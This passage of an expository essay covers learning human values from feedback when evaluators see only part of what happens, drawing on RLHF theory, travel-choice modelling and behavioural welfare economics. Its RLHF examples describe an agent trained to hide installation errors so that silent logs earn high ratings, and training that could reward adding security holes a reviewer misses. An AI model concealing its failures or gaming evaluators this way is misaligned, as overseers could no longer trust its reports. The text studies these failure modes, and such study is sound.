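Utilities of 10 and 2 satisfy this equation, but so do 8 and 10, which would make noisy flats the better ones to build. Lang and colleagues describe a case in which the simpler model does better. Every option looks exactly as good as it is, so standard RLHF finds the best one. If a developer includes the person's beliefs, many reward functions fit the person's choices, and some of them favour a worse option.

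### A judge who knows exactly what to expect

The builder's tenants went on believing that 80% of silent flats were quiet after he had stopped building quiet ones. In an appendix, Lang and colleagues consider a judge who would never make this mistake, because she knows the agent's policy and the dynamics of its environment and updates her beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule. For her, J_obs(π) = J(π), so every policy looks as good on average as it is, and leaving perception out does no harm on average.

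As in Good's proof about free information, the judge's possible later beliefs average to the belief she started with. This judge knows the policy and the dynamics, so she starts with the true probability of every course of events. Her estimates after seeing the observations therefore average to the true average return. She could give correct feedback about a policy without seeing any observations, by working out what it will achieve.

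In the CUDA example, where installation succeeds half the time and r is 1, this judge interprets a silent log differently depending on the policy. If the agent always stops after installing the drivers, she takes a silent log to mean that it stopped, which is worth 1. If it tries to install CUDA and hides any errors, she takes a silent log to mean that installation failed, which is worth −5. Successes appear in the log and are worth 11, so she values the policy that hides errors at 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, which is its true return. Unlike the undecided judge, she therefore prefers the policy that logs errors, which averages 3.5.

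Even this judge gets single cases wrong. Her errors cancel out only on average, which would be of little help to a tenant who rents just one flat.

A bigger problem for developers is that she has to form new beliefs for each policy. A reward model gives each course of events one fixed score, so it can't score a silent log at both 1 and −5. Suppose the developer collects her judgements of silent logs while the agent always stops, and scores silence at 1. If he then trains a policy on that score, hiding errors appears to return 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 1 = 6, twice its true return. To avoid this, he would have to tell her exactly how each new policy behaves and ask her again. Lang and colleagues call their assumptions unrealistic and don't use the result elsewhere in the paper.

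### The dispute in travel research

Researchers who study how people choose between cars, buses and bicycles have long disagreed about whether their models should include perceptions. The traditional models explain choices using things an outsider can observe, such as travel times, fares and the traveller's age. Some economists proposed adding perceptions and attitudes in the 1980s, and Moshe Ben-Akiva and colleagues helped popularize the idea in 2002. In the newer models, a perception such as how comfortable the bus is is treated as a latent variable, which researchers estimate partly from survey questions, such as how strongly people agree that the bus is comfortable.

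A simple version has two equations:

utility of the bus = b × travel time + g × perceived comfort + random error,

perceived comfort = a × travel time + personal variation.

Suppose ten more minutes on the bus directly lower its utility by 0.2. They also lower its perceived comfort by half a point, and each point of comfort adds 0.6 to utility. The total effect is −0.2 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.5. A researcher can estimate this total from travel times and choices without considering perceived comfort.

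Vij and Walker (2016), in *How, when and why integrated choice and latent variable models*, prove that this works for the most common form of these models. Replacing perceived comfort in the first equation with the right-hand side of the second gives

utility of the bus = (b + g × a) × travel time + g × personal variation + random error.

This model leaves out perceptions but gives every choice the same probability as the original. Modelling perceptions therefore doesn't make forecasts more accurate when a researcher has only observable facts to forecast from.

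The personal variation has to stay in the model, because people in the same situation don't all perceive the same thing. Suppose half of all tenants view a noisy flat at midday and half at night, so that its average perceived value is 0.5 × 8.4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.2. An analyst who fits the plain logistic rule would infer a different value from each comparison, and neither would match this average. About 40% of the tenants prefer the noisy flat to flat B, which implies a value of 6.6, and about 55% prefer it to a flat worth 4, which implies 4.2. A *mixed logit* model avoids this problem by letting the value vary at random between people, so that the same flat can be worth 8.4 to one tenant and 2 to another. Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train showed in 2000 that such models can approximate, as closely as one likes, the choice probabilities of any model in which people maximise a partly random utility.

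Vij and Walker checked their proof on simulated data about bicycle ownership. The simulated decisions depended on each person's age and two attitudes, environmentalism and susceptibility to peer pressure. In 400 data sets of 100 to 1,000 people each, a model without the attitudes fitted the choices and predicted new ones as well as the model that had generated the data.

Several earlier studies reported that models with latent variables fitted better than models without them. Vij and Walker explain that the models without them were too simple, because they left out facts such as age that the other models included as causes of people's attitudes. Latent variables can improve a forecast if the forecaster also has people's survey answers, and if observable facts don't predict well what those people think. But a planner who wants to know how many people will use a new bus line in ten years can't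 survey them yet.

The simpler model can still miss effects that matter for forecasting. In one of the simulations, each step up in age group directly lowered the utility of owning a bicycle by 0.83, but also raised it by 0.27 through environmentalism and by 0.56 through peer pressure. These effects add up to zero, and the simpler model found no significant effect of age. If older people hold these attitudes because of when they were born, and not because of their age, people will keep their attitudes as the population ages, and only the direct effect will apply. Bicycle ownership will then fall, but the simpler model will predict no change. A researcher who has modelled the attitudes separately can forecast the fall, but only by assuming that age doesn't cause the attitudes.

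Modelling attitudes can also make the estimates less precise. In one of Vij and Walker's simulations, with 100 people in each data set, the standard error of the total effect of age was 7.67 in the model with attitudes and 0.16 in the model without. With 1,000 people, the two models were equally precise. In another simulation, with a different set of causal links, the model with attitudes was more precise at every sample size.

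The main argument for including perceptions has been that they help to design policies. Researchers find that people who think well of public transport use it more, so they recommend a marketing campaign to improve its image. Chorus and Kroesen (2014) object that the data don't support this advice in *On the (im-)possibility of deriving transport policy implications from hybrid choice models*. Nearly all such studies measure each person's perceptions only once, so they can show that people who think well of the bus are more likely to take it than people who don't, but not that changing someone's mind about the bus would change how they travel.

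Comparing different people can sometimes show what would happen if one person changed. If a child ten inches taller than Lucy can reach a book on the top shelf, Lucy will be able to reach it when she has grown ten inches. Perceptions are different because the choice itself can change them. Someone who starts taking the bus may discover that it is better than she thought, and someone who drives may criticize the bus to justify using the car. Or a person may both rate the bus badly and avoid it because he hates sitting next to strangers, in which case an advertisement about punctuality will do little. Chorus and Kroesen cite studies in which car users overestimated how long the same trip would take by public transport and underestimated how satisfied they would be with it. These false beliefs might keep them driving, or they might be excuses for it.

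Chorus and Kroesen would solve this by running an experiment. Researchers would measure people's perceptions and travel choices, show the campaign to a randomly selected half of them, and then measure both again. Shaheen and colleagues did something similar in the cliff experiment. Without an experiment, Chorus and Kroesen consider it safer to forecast the effects of something that influences perceptions, such as car ownership, than the effects of changing perceptions directly.

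Vij and Walker accept these concerns but reply that observable facts raise them too. For example, most models treat the destination of a trip as given, although a person may choose a different shop when she walks than when she drives. Vij and Walker also concede that perceptions and attitudes are more likely than settled values to change in response to a choice. Most of the objection therefore still applies to perceptions. To forecast the effect of a campaign to improve the bus's image, a planner needs a model with a term for that image, but the term doesn't help much unless the data show what people do when their perceptions change.

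### A test that needs no description of perception

Analysts can also allow for imperfect perception without specifying what people perceive. *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception* (Caplin and Martin, 2015) develops a test of whether someone makes the best of whatever information she has. Suppose her average utility would have been higher if she had chosen option b every time she chose option a. Then she was using her information badly, because she could have followed the rule "whenever I am about to choose a, choose b instead" without learning anything more.

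She passes the test if, for every pair of options a and b,

Σ P(s) × P(a|s) × [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] ≥ 0, summed over the possible states s.

Here P(s) is how often state s occurs, and P(a|s) is how often she chooses a when it does. The formula has no term for observations or beliefs, so the analyst needs only the true states, the choices people made in each, and their utilities.

Suppose half of all flats like flat A are noisy, and tenants choose between one of these flats and flat B. A quiet flat is worth 3 more than flat B and a noisy one is worth 5 less. One group of tenants takes every such flat over flat B. The test compares this with always taking flat B:

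0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−5) = 1.5 − 2.5 = −1.

They fail, because they would gain an average of 1 by always taking flat B. Another group takes 90% of the quiet flats and 20% of the noisy ones. For the occasions on which they took flat A, the sum is

0.5 × 0.9 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.2 × (−5) = 1.35 − 0.5 = 0.85.

For the occasions on which they took flat B, it is

0.5 × 0.1 × (−3) + 0.5 × 0.8 × 5 = −0.15 + 2 = 1.85.

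Neither sum is negative, so these tenants pass. The analyst doesn't need to know whether they listened at the wall, talked to the neighbours or came back at night.

In an earlier version of the paper, Caplin and Martin (2011) prove that people pass exactly when some kind of perception, however poor, could explain their choices if they had *rational expectations*, meaning that they knew how likely each outcome was given what they perceived. The tenants who took every flat can't have been choosing the best option given correct beliefs, whatever they saw or heard. They may have believed that 80% of silent flats are quiet, when only half are. If 80% really had been quiet, these tenants would have passed, since 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.4.

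But the tenants may fail because the analyst has their utilities wrong, rather than because their beliefs are false. If a noisy flat is worth 5 to them instead of 2, the sum becomes 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and they pass. An analyst who was sure the tenants' beliefs were correct would conclude that they don't mind noise very much. If those beliefs were actually false, the analyst would be mistaking a false belief for a taste.

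People may also fail the test because they choose partly at random. Suppose four in five flats are quiet and all tenants know it. If they follow the logistic rule, about 20% will still take flat B after a silent viewing, and each of them would gain 1.4 on average by switching to flat A. They fail the test even though their beliefs are correct and their tastes are ordinary. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* that such tests can therefore help distinguish people who perceive their options unclearly from people who perceive them clearly but respond erratically.

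If an analyst doesn't know people's utilities, he can use the test to narrow them down. Suppose he knows only how often the second group of tenants took each kind of flat, and assumes that they have rational expectations. The two sums then imply that they prefer a quiet flat A to flat B, and flat B to a noisy flat A. They also imply that what a tenant loses by taking a noisy flat A instead of flat B is between one eighth and 4.5 times what she gains by taking a quiet one. The true figure is about 1.7 times. The range is wide, but the analyst can find it without assuming anything about what the tenants noticed.

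The test can also show that people who seem to change their minds may have stable preferences. In an example from the 2011 version, a person chooses between two actions, say pressing a left or a right button. In half of the rounds, the left button gives prize X and the right one gives prize Y, and in the other half the prizes are swapped. She presses the left button in 90% of the first kind of round and 70% of the second, so she gets X 90% of the time in the first kind and only 30% in the second. Her preference seems to have reversed. But she gets X in 56% of the rounds where she presses left and 75% of those where she presses right, so X is the more likely prize whichever button she presses. Her choices therefore fit a constant preference for X and a poor view of which button gives it.

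Outside the laboratory, analysts seldom know the true state behind each choice. If they know only how often people end up with each prize, Caplin and Martin can offer just a weaker condition, that people must do better on average than they would by picking at random.

In experiments on perception, people usually pass the full test. Participants in Caplin and Martin's experiment made many mistakes but always passed. Caplin and colleagues applied the test to five tasks from three earlier studies, pooling the choices of all participants. The pooled choices failed only in a task about judging angles, in the sessions with the smaller prize. In another task, people looked at 100 coloured balls and said whether 51 were red or 51 were blue. When a correct answer earned only a 5% chance of winning $40, they were right 67% of the time. Whichever colour they named, they were right more often than wrong,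 so always giving the opposite answer would not have helped.

When a correct answer earned a 95% chance of the $40, accuracy rose to 75%. People apparently looked more carefully at the same balls. Caplin and colleagues therefore also tested a stricter hypothesis, that people's capacity to perceive is fixed and rewards affect only how they use it. They rejected it in three of the five tasks. The effect was largest when people judged how many dots were on a screen. If participants had paid as much attention when the rewards were smallest as when they were largest, they would have earned about 50% more in the low-reward rounds. In the task about angles, larger rewards made no clear difference.

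If people look harder when more is at stake, P(o|s) changes with the stakes, and a reduced-form model fitted to small decisions may fail for large ones. A tenant who needs a flat for a week may be satisfied with a midday viewing, but one about to sign a ten-year lease has good reason to come back at night.

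## How exactly must a model know what people believe?

A night visit would also help an analyst find out how much tenants value quiet. Even if he knows what tenants believe, their midday choices give him only the builder's equation, 0.8 × u(quiet) + 0.2 × u(noisy) = 8.4. Raising u(quiet) by 1 and lowering u(noisy) by 4 leaves the left-hand side unchanged, so utilities of 11 and −2 explain the choices as well as 10 and 2 do. If a single night visit reveals that the flat is quiet, he can infer from tenants' choices after the visit that a quiet flat is worth 10, and the equation then gives 2 for a noisy one.

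### What choices reveal when beliefs are known

Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this result, their Theorem 5.2. They assume that the developer knows what the judge sees and exactly what she believes afterwards, that her choices follow the logistic rule applied to the returns she expects, and that he has unlimited comparisons. Let G be her true return function and G′ a change to it. Apart from adding a constant to every return, the change leaves all her choices the same exactly when

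- Σ B(x|o) × G′(x) = 0, summed over the courses of events x, for every observation o she might make, and
- G′ could itself be a return function, meaning that it adds up rewards for the separate states in a course of events.

Lang and colleagues call the set of all such changes the *ambiguity*. If the ambiguity contains only zero, her choices determine the returns up to a constant, and the constant doesn't affect which policy is best. Otherwise, no method can pick out the true returns from her choices alone.

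The condition on averages is the same as the tenants' equation. The condition about separate states can resolve ambiguity that the averages leave, as in the NumPy example. The judge's choices about silent logs determine only the average of two returns, one for stopping after Python and one for a quiet installation. But the agent can also try to install NumPy before Python, which fails and leaves an error message. Comparing that log with an empty one shows how much a failed attempt lowers the return. Because returns are sums of rewards for states, a failure lowers the return by the same amount after Python is installed. The developer can therefore add this amount to the return of a visible NumPy failure to get the return of stopping after Python, and then use the average to get the return of a quiet installation.

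He has no such route in the CUDA example, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. Both kinds of success are worth 11. If the judge considers them equally likely, her choices also fit returns of 21 for success with the messages off and 1 for success with them on, since these also average 11. With an even chance of success and a penalty of 1 for hiding a failure, hiding errors then appears to return 8 on average, and logging them −1.5. An agent trained on these returns will hide its errors, even though the developer described the judge's beliefs perfectly.

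Lang and colleagues tried out belief modelling on a simulated judge, using four cases in which standard RLHF selects the wrong policy.

| Case | Judge's reading of a silent log | Standard RLHF | With beliefs modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, succeeds half the time | 50% sure of a hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, succeeds one time in ten | 90% sure of a hidden failure | Tries and logs errors | Stops (best) |
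| NumPy, succeeds half the time | 90% sure of a quiet success | Stops | Installs quietly (best) |
| NumPy, succeeds half the time | 10% sure of a quiet success | Installs verbosely | Installs quietly (best) |

Modelling her beliefs led to the best policy in three of the four cases. Both CUDA cases are ambiguous, however, because many return functions fit the choices, so Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second row to luck. The procedure happened to settle on a harmless return function, although the choices gave no reason to prefer it. This luck did not vary between training runs, since all ten ended with the same policy.

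The two NumPy cases show that the method can work when there is no ambiguity. They are an easy test, since the program received the judge's exact choice probabilities as well as her exact beliefs.

### Small mistakes about beliefs

A developer will usually know a judge's beliefs only roughly. Lang and colleagues' Theorem 5.4 shows that this need not be fatal. Suppose there is no ambiguity, and the beliefs he assumes differ from her real ones by at most a small amount ρ. He chooses the return function that comes closest to reproducing her evaluations under the beliefs he assumes. The size of his error is then at most

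ρ × (size of G) × Q,

where Q depends on her real beliefs and on which return functions are possible. Halving his mistake about her beliefs halves this limit. A similar limit holds for the average return of every policy, so the policy he ends up with can't be much worse than the best one.

How small the mistake has to be depends on Q, which is large when the beliefs only just rule out ambiguity. Suppose the analyst thinks a silent midday viewing leaves tenants 75% sure of quiet, when they are really 80% sure. To get a second equation, he uses their choices after one other kind of viewing, for which he knows their beliefs exactly. The table shows the utilities he infers. The true ones are 10 and 2.

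| Other viewing | Tenants' probability of quiet | Inferred u(quiet) | Inferred u(noisy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet flat at night | 100% | 10 | 3.6 |
| Midday, bass line through the wall | 60% | 11.1 | 0.4 |
| Midday, faint hum | 78% | 7.1 | 12.4 |

In the last row he concludes that tenants like noise. The hum actually lowered their confidence from 80% to 78%, and they valued the flat slightly less. But he believes it raised their confidence from 75% to 78%, so it seems to him that a better chance of quiet made the flat less attractive. The same error of five percentage points has a limited effect on his conclusion when the two viewings lead to very different beliefs, but reverses it when they lead to similar ones.

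Theorem 5.4 gives no protection if some ambiguity remains. It limits the harm when a developer corrects for the judge's beliefs but is slightly wrong about what they are. The theorem that Dandekar and colleagues prove instead limits the harm when the judge is wrong about the machine and nobody corrects for it.

### Mistakes that build up over time

Theorem 5.4 takes the error in the beliefs as given and assumes unlimited comparisons. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* examines how such an error can arise and what happens when comparisons are limited. Its learning system can't see the state of the world, so it keeps a running estimate, which it updates by Bayes' rule after each action and observation. It makes these updates using a slightly wrong model of the dynamics and observations, learned from data, but the judge's choices follow the beliefs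 that the correct model would give.

Each update adds some new error, at most c on average, and carries over at most a fraction α of the old error. After t steps, the average distance between the system's beliefs and the correct ones is at most

c × (1 + α + α² + … + α^(t−1)) = c × (1 − α^t) / (1 − α).

On this measure, a belief of 0.75 in quiet is 0.05 away from a belief of 0.8. If c is 0.01, the average distance never exceeds 0.02 when α is 0.5, or 0.1 when α is 0.9, however long the system runs.

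The value of α comes from the formula

α = (1 − κ_P) × (4 − 3κ_Φ).

κ_P measures how much the possible next states of two current states overlap, taking the pair that overlaps least. It is 1 if the current state makes no difference to what happens next, and 0 if some pair of states can never lead to the same next state. κ_Φ measures the same overlap for the observations that different states produce. When observations are uninformative, α is 1 − κ_P. When they are nearly conclusive, κ_P has to be above about three quarters to keep α below 1, because a Bayesian update can magnify an existing error.

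This condition is demanding. A robot that moves one square at a time can't reach the same square in one move from opposite ends of a large grid, so κ_P is 0, α is at least 1, and the guarantee does not apply. The paper acknowledges that its condition may be too cautious for nearly deterministic worlds.

The system then estimates the judge's values from N comparisons, using the ordinary logistic rule with its own inexact beliefs. The upper limit on the estimate's error has two parts. The statistical part shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The other part comes from the error in the system's beliefs and from a correction that keeps the estimate stable. It is roughly proportional to √ε, where ε is the average error in those beliefs along a course of events, so halving it requires cutting ε to about a quarter. More comparisons do not reduce this second part, so they lower the limit very little once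 N reaches some multiple of 1/ε.

The formulas are better at showing how errors grow and shrink than how large they are. The statistical part includes a factor of about e^(2M), where M is the largest absolute return a course of events can have. If returns range from −5 to 5, this factor is about 22,000, and offsetting it would take almost 500 million comparisons. The paper compares the limits with actual errors only in synthetic experiments.

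In this set-up, the judge reasons perfectly and only the learning system makes errors. But the analysis of the comparisons depends only on the distance between the beliefs behind the choices and the beliefs the system substitutes for them. The same limit should therefore apply when a developer is slightly wrong about what a fallible human judge believes, as long as the judge's choices still follow the logistic rule.

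### Features in place of whole histories

Nobody could write down B(x|o) for every possible course of events in a software session with thousands of log lines. Lang and Forré (2025) address this problem in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, where scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully evaluate. They assume that the human evaluator thinks in *features*, such as whether a program works or has a security hole.

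Let f_k(x) be the amount of feature k that a course of events x really has, b_k(o) the amount that the judge believes it has after observing o, and w_k how much she values that feature. The true return and her rating are then

G(x) = Σ f_k(x) × w_k and rating(o) = Σ b_k(o) × w_k, summed over the features k.

The developer knows f, b and the ratings, and wants to find w. The believed features can differ from the real ones even when nothing is hidden, because a person can read every line of a program and still miss a flaw in it.

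A few ratings may be enough. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a child, Alice, cares about four features of stories: rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her ratings of four stories with different mixtures of these features give four equations. Solving them shows that she values the features at −2, 2, 1 and −1 respectively, and the developer can then work out what any other story is worth to her. With only three ratings, he could still find these values if he knew in advance that children like scary stories exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons.

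As another example, suppose a reviewer gives 5 to a program that works and −5 to a working program in which she spots a security hole, so a hole is worth −10 to her. She also gives 5 to a third working program because she overlooks its hole. A developer who knows she overlooked it can correct that rating to −5. But if she had never noticed a hole in any program, her ratings would fit any value for holes, including a large positive one, and an AI system trained with that positive value might add holes on purpose.

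Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if the ratings determine the true returns. This is guaranteed if every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the judge sometimes believes she is seeing. The program with the overlooked hole meets this condition because its real features, working and insecure, are the ones she saw in the program she rated at −5. Completeness therefore doesn't require her to be right about each case. She could reveal how much she dislikes holes by rating a safe program that she wrongly thought had one. But the developer needs her to sometimes believe she is seeing each kind of fault that the system could produce, and he needs to know when she does.

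The developer also has to know f, the features that each course of events really has, and this can be as hard as the original problem. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a trivial belief model whose only feature is "goodness". The real goodness of a course of events is its true return, the believed goodness is the judge's rating, and the value of goodness is 1. This model is correct for every judge. But to write it down, he would have to know how good each course of events really is, which is what he set out to learn. A belief model is therefore useful only if the developer can know it more easily than the values it is meant to reveal.

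### Letting a richer model stand in

Knowing a person's features exactly is also hard, as the tenant's idea of a peaceful flat showed. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a developer can use a different model from the judge's own. One model *covers* another if, whatever values the judge has in her own model, some values in the covering model produce the same true returns and the same ratings. If the covering model is also complete, any values in it that fit her ratings give the correct returns, so the developer doesn't need to find out which features she uses.

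It is enough for one fixed set of weights to convert the covering model's features into hers, both for the features things really have and for those she believes they have. Suppose "peaceful" means the sound of a fountain minus the sound of traffic, and each unit of peacefulness is worth 2 to the tenant. An analyst who doesn't know her concept can record fountain and traffic sounds separately, give each unit of fountain sound a value of 2 and each unit of traffic sound a value of −2, and get the same returns and ratings. But if she hears no traffic at midday and calls the flat peaceful, his description of her beliefs must leave out the traffic too.

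A richer model may leave more ambiguity. If the tenant never notices traffic at any viewing, her rating of a flat with a fountain is enough to fix the value of peacefulness in her own model. From the same rating, the analyst can learn what a fountain is worth to her, but not the value she places on traffic. So her model is complete in this situation, and his isn't unless he can add further knowledge about her values.

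Lang and Forré's main example shows how such knowledge can help. A hand and a button are each on one square of a two-by-two grid, and the hand earns a reward for pressing while on the button's square. The judge looks at the grid from below, so she sees how far left or right things are but not how high up. She doesn't care which way round the scene is, so she distinguishes only three kinds of press: on the button, next to it and diagonally opposite it.

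The developer's model treats all 16 arrangements of hand and button as different. It covers her model, but it is ambiguous. Two arrangements that mirror each other top to bottom look identical from below, and she considers them equally likely, so he could add 1 to the value of a press in one and subtract 1 in the other without changing any rating.

The ambiguity disappears if he assumes that rotated and mirrored scenes have the same value and that only presses can be worth anything. He then has three unknown values. Some sequences of views are possible only if the hand pressed diagonally opposite the button, which fixes the value of that kind of press. Others involve only opposite and adjacent presses, so he can work out the value of an adjacent press next, and finally that of a press on the button. His richer model is now as good as hers. This depends on his being right about the symmetry.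 He is right here by construction, but a person may care which way up things are for reasons he doesn't know.

### Features from inside a neural network

For real tasks, the developer needs a model rich enough to cover whatever features a human judge might use. Lang and Forré propose to take one from a *foundation model*, a large neural network trained on broad data. When such a network processes a record of an AI system's work, it produces a long list of internal numbers called activations. Researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to weighted sums of activations, and a weighted sum is the kind of translation that covering requires. The theorem requires only that this translation exists, so nobody has to write it down.

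The developer would first give the network what the judge saw and use the activations as her believed features. He would then fit one weight to each activation so that the weighted sums match her ratings. Finally, he would give the network the full record and apply the same weights to the new activations, which stand for the real features. The resulting sum estimates the true return, and he can use it to train the AI system.

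The difficult part is getting activations that reflect what the judge believes and leave out what only the network can work out. If her only problem is missing information, it may be enough to show the network exactly what she saw. This would be ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model sees the full record only after the developer has fitted it to her judgements. But if she overlooks a security hole in plain view, the network has to overlook it too. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the network to think like a typical human evaluator, training it further to do so, or using a less capable version from an earlier stage of its training.

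Lang and Forré describe this as the most speculative part of their proposal and report no experiments. A network may give the same answers as a person while its activations represent things she missed. They cite research in which activations sometimes indicated whether a statement was true even when the network's output was false. If the activations represent a hole that the judge missed, the fitting procedure will treat her good rating as evidence that she doesn't mind the hole. More hopefully, they mention a network trained to predict people's behaviour in psychological experiments, whose activations also helped to predict the brain activity of people doing the same task. An earlier version of a network may be less capable than the final one, but it won't necessarily miss the same things as a human reviewer.

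The theory requires the network to cover the judge's model exactly, and Lang and Forré give no counterpart to Theorem 5.4 for a network that covers it only approximately. They also assume that the judge's values are a weighted sum of features and that the estimated return function can use the complete record. The main theorems use numerical ratings. If the judge only compares options, the developer knows her ratings only up to a constant. This is harmless when the feature amounts add up to the same total in every case, but activations do not generally have that property. An estimate that looks accurate at first may also fail later, because training the AI system can produce behaviour unlike any the developer used to fit the weights.

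Experiments on these theories have so far used simulated judges, as in the four installation cases. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that explicit belief models need hand-written belief states that don't carry over to open-ended tasks. Foundation models are supposed to make the hand-writing unnecessary, but this hasn't been tested. Lang and Forré suggest beginning with simulated judges in small environments, where a researcher can calculate the ambiguity exactly and predict when the method should fail. They also suggest testing the weakest assumption separately, by translating the activations of a network that imitates a human evaluator into readable features and checking whether the network misses what people miss.

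## Should a model follow mistaken perceptions, correct for them, or inform the person?

A developer who knew exactly which flaw a reviewer had overlooked would still have to decide what to do about it. Suppose a letting agent faces the same decision. The tenant has viewed flat A at midday, believes it is probably quiet at night, and asks him to rent it for her. He has read the listing's noise record for the past month, which shows that the flat is loud at night, but she hasn't read it. He can *follow* her choice and sign for flat A, *correct* it by signing for flat B, or *inform* her by showing her the record and letting her choose again.

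If her utilities are 10 for a quiet flat A, 2 for a noisy one and 7 for flat B, following her choice leaves her with 2, while correcting for her mistake or informing her gets her 7. But suppose the agent thinks there is only an 80% chance that those are her utilities, and a 20% chance that she loves the view from flat A so much that it is worth 9 to her even with the noise. On average, following is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 9 = 3.4, and correcting is worth 7. Informing is worth 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 9 = 7.4, because she will take flat A only if it suits her.

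Informing has the highest value here as long as she understands the record, believes it, and loses less than 0.4 in time and trouble by reading it. If he had been only 25% sure that she minds noise, even following would have had a higher value than correcting, 7.25 compared with 7. These calculations consider only how good a flat she gets, but many people think it also matters who chooses.

### Following the choice

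The argument from autonomy is that the tenant will live in the flat, so the decision is hers even if she makes it badly. Anyone who overrules her also has to claim to know what she really wants, and her choices alone can't prove that claim. In practice, an agent who is allowed to overrule mistaken choices also has a reason to find mistakes, especially if he earns a higher commission on flat B.

Thoma (2021) describes this opposition to paternalism as an ideal that most economists share. She asks whether welfare economics can still meet that ideal, given behavioural research showing how often people's choices are inconsistent or depend on the context. If the tenant picks one flat when a listing opens with the floor area and another when it opens with the noise level, the agent can't work out which flat to rent just by following her choice.

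*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a rule for such cases. Option x ranks above option y if the person never chooses y when x is available, however the options are presented. If she sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other, the rule leaves them unranked.

This ranking can't contain a cycle, provided that we know what she would choose from every set of options. If x ranked above y, y above z, and z above x, then when offered all three she could not choose y, because x is available, or z, because y is available, or x, because z is available. But she would choose something, so there can be no such cycle. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other rule ranks more pairs without sometimes ranking an option she chose below one she passed over.

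Their model of an arbitrary influence on choice helps show how much the rule can leave undecided. Suppose a tenant values a flat at its size score plus d times its quiet score, where d is 1 when the listing begins with the floor area and 2 when it begins with the noise level.

| Flat | Size | Quiet | Value if size comes first | Value if noise comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 8 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
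| D | 6.5 | 2 | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| E | 3 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| F | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

She never chooses flat F when another flat is available, so it ranks last. Changing the wording reverses her order of the other three, so the rule ranks only the three pairs that include F, out of six. If the second wording raised d only to 1.6, she would reverse her choice only between C and D, and the rule would rank five pairs.

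Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, measured how often this happens with real choices. In one data set, 102 students chose between plans that paid the same total in different instalments, and 54 of them chose inconsistently. For these 54, the rule ranked an average of 80% of the pairs of plans, but it gave none of them a complete ranking. The other data set covered ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 people who lived alone. All of these shoppers were inconsistent at some point, but the rule ranked 99.2% of the pairs of shopping baskets that each of them had bought. However, the grocery data don't include every possible set of options, and the ranking contained a cycle for 19% of shoppers.

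These figures show that ordinary inconsistency doesn't make the rule useless. They are less informative about cases where a seller designs the presentation, because neither data set came from an attempt to change people's choices by presenting the same options differently.

Mandler's *Indecisiveness in behavioral welfare economics* (2014) uses a closely related rule to prove a more pessimistic result about whole societies. If people's preferences differ even slightly between presentations, every way of distributing goods can become impossible to improve on, because any change fails to count as an improvement for at least one person. A government would then have no reason to correct a small distortion in a market. Bernheim and Rangel reply to an earlier version of this argument that the set of such distributions shrinks towards the usual set as the effects of presentation get weaker. Their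 reply is reassuring when policies differ greatly. But flats C and D stayed unranked even when the wording had less influence, because they are close in value, and the policies a government must choose between are often close too.

### Which choices should count?

The tenant chooses flat A without having read the noise record. Suppose she would choose flat B after reading it. If both choices count, the rule leaves the two flats unranked, and the agent can't object to her taking flat A.

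Bernheim and Rangel don't think both should count. They would drop any choice in which a person misperceived her options because she overlooked or forgot something, forecast badly, or learned more slowly than her information allowed. That would remove the midday choice and leave flat B ranked above flat A. They call a choice a mistake if it was made under such conditions and conflicts with what the person chooses under better ones. One of their examples is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, not because they want to be run over but because they overlook what they know, that traffic comes from the right.

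The definition covers the tenant because the record was available to her. If no record had existed, Bernheim and Rangel would describe her options by the information she had. She would then have chosen a flat with an 80% chance of being quiet, and that choice would still count.

They would use evidence other than choices to decide which choices to drop. Suppose someone picks one option after hearing a description and a different one after a description that was partly in writing. If we learn that the room was too dark to read in, we should go by the first choice. A test of what the person knew, or her own statement that she misunderstood, can also show which choice to drop. They reject going by whatever she chooses most often, because the only presentation she understands may be an unusual one. Asking her which of her choices to respect doesn't solve the problem either, since her answer is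 another choice that may depend on how the question is asked.

Economists already use this approach for taxes that shops add at the till. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) reports that some researchers assume shoppers choose well when the labelled price includes the tax, and judge their other choices by that standard. If someone buys an item labelled $10 when 8% tax is added at the till, but not when it is labelled $10.80 with tax included, these researchers conclude that she was better off without it.

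Without this kind of pruning, the rule may also rank a flat below every other flat simply because it always appears on the tenth page of search results and no one has seen it. But once the agent starts dropping choices, he is deciding which of her choices express what she wants, rather than just following her.

### What she would want if she knew

With the noise record, the agent can at least point to a choice the tenant would make after reading one document. Philosophers have proposed the more general standard of what a person would want if she were fully informed. In 1977, John Harsanyi distinguished between *manifest* preferences, which show in behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, and *true* preferences, which a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a good state of mind for choosing.

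Richard Brandt applied a similar test to desires in 1979. He called a desire rational if it would survive *cognitive psychotherapy*, his name for confronting a person repeatedly and vividly with the relevant facts. A man who avoids all dogs because one bit him as a child might lose his aversion if he often reminded himself how rarely dogs bite.

Peter Railton added a refinement in 1986, using the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, without realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie might want nothing to drink for himself, since he would be a different person in a different condition. Railton therefore asks what the informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want, and the answer is clear fluids.

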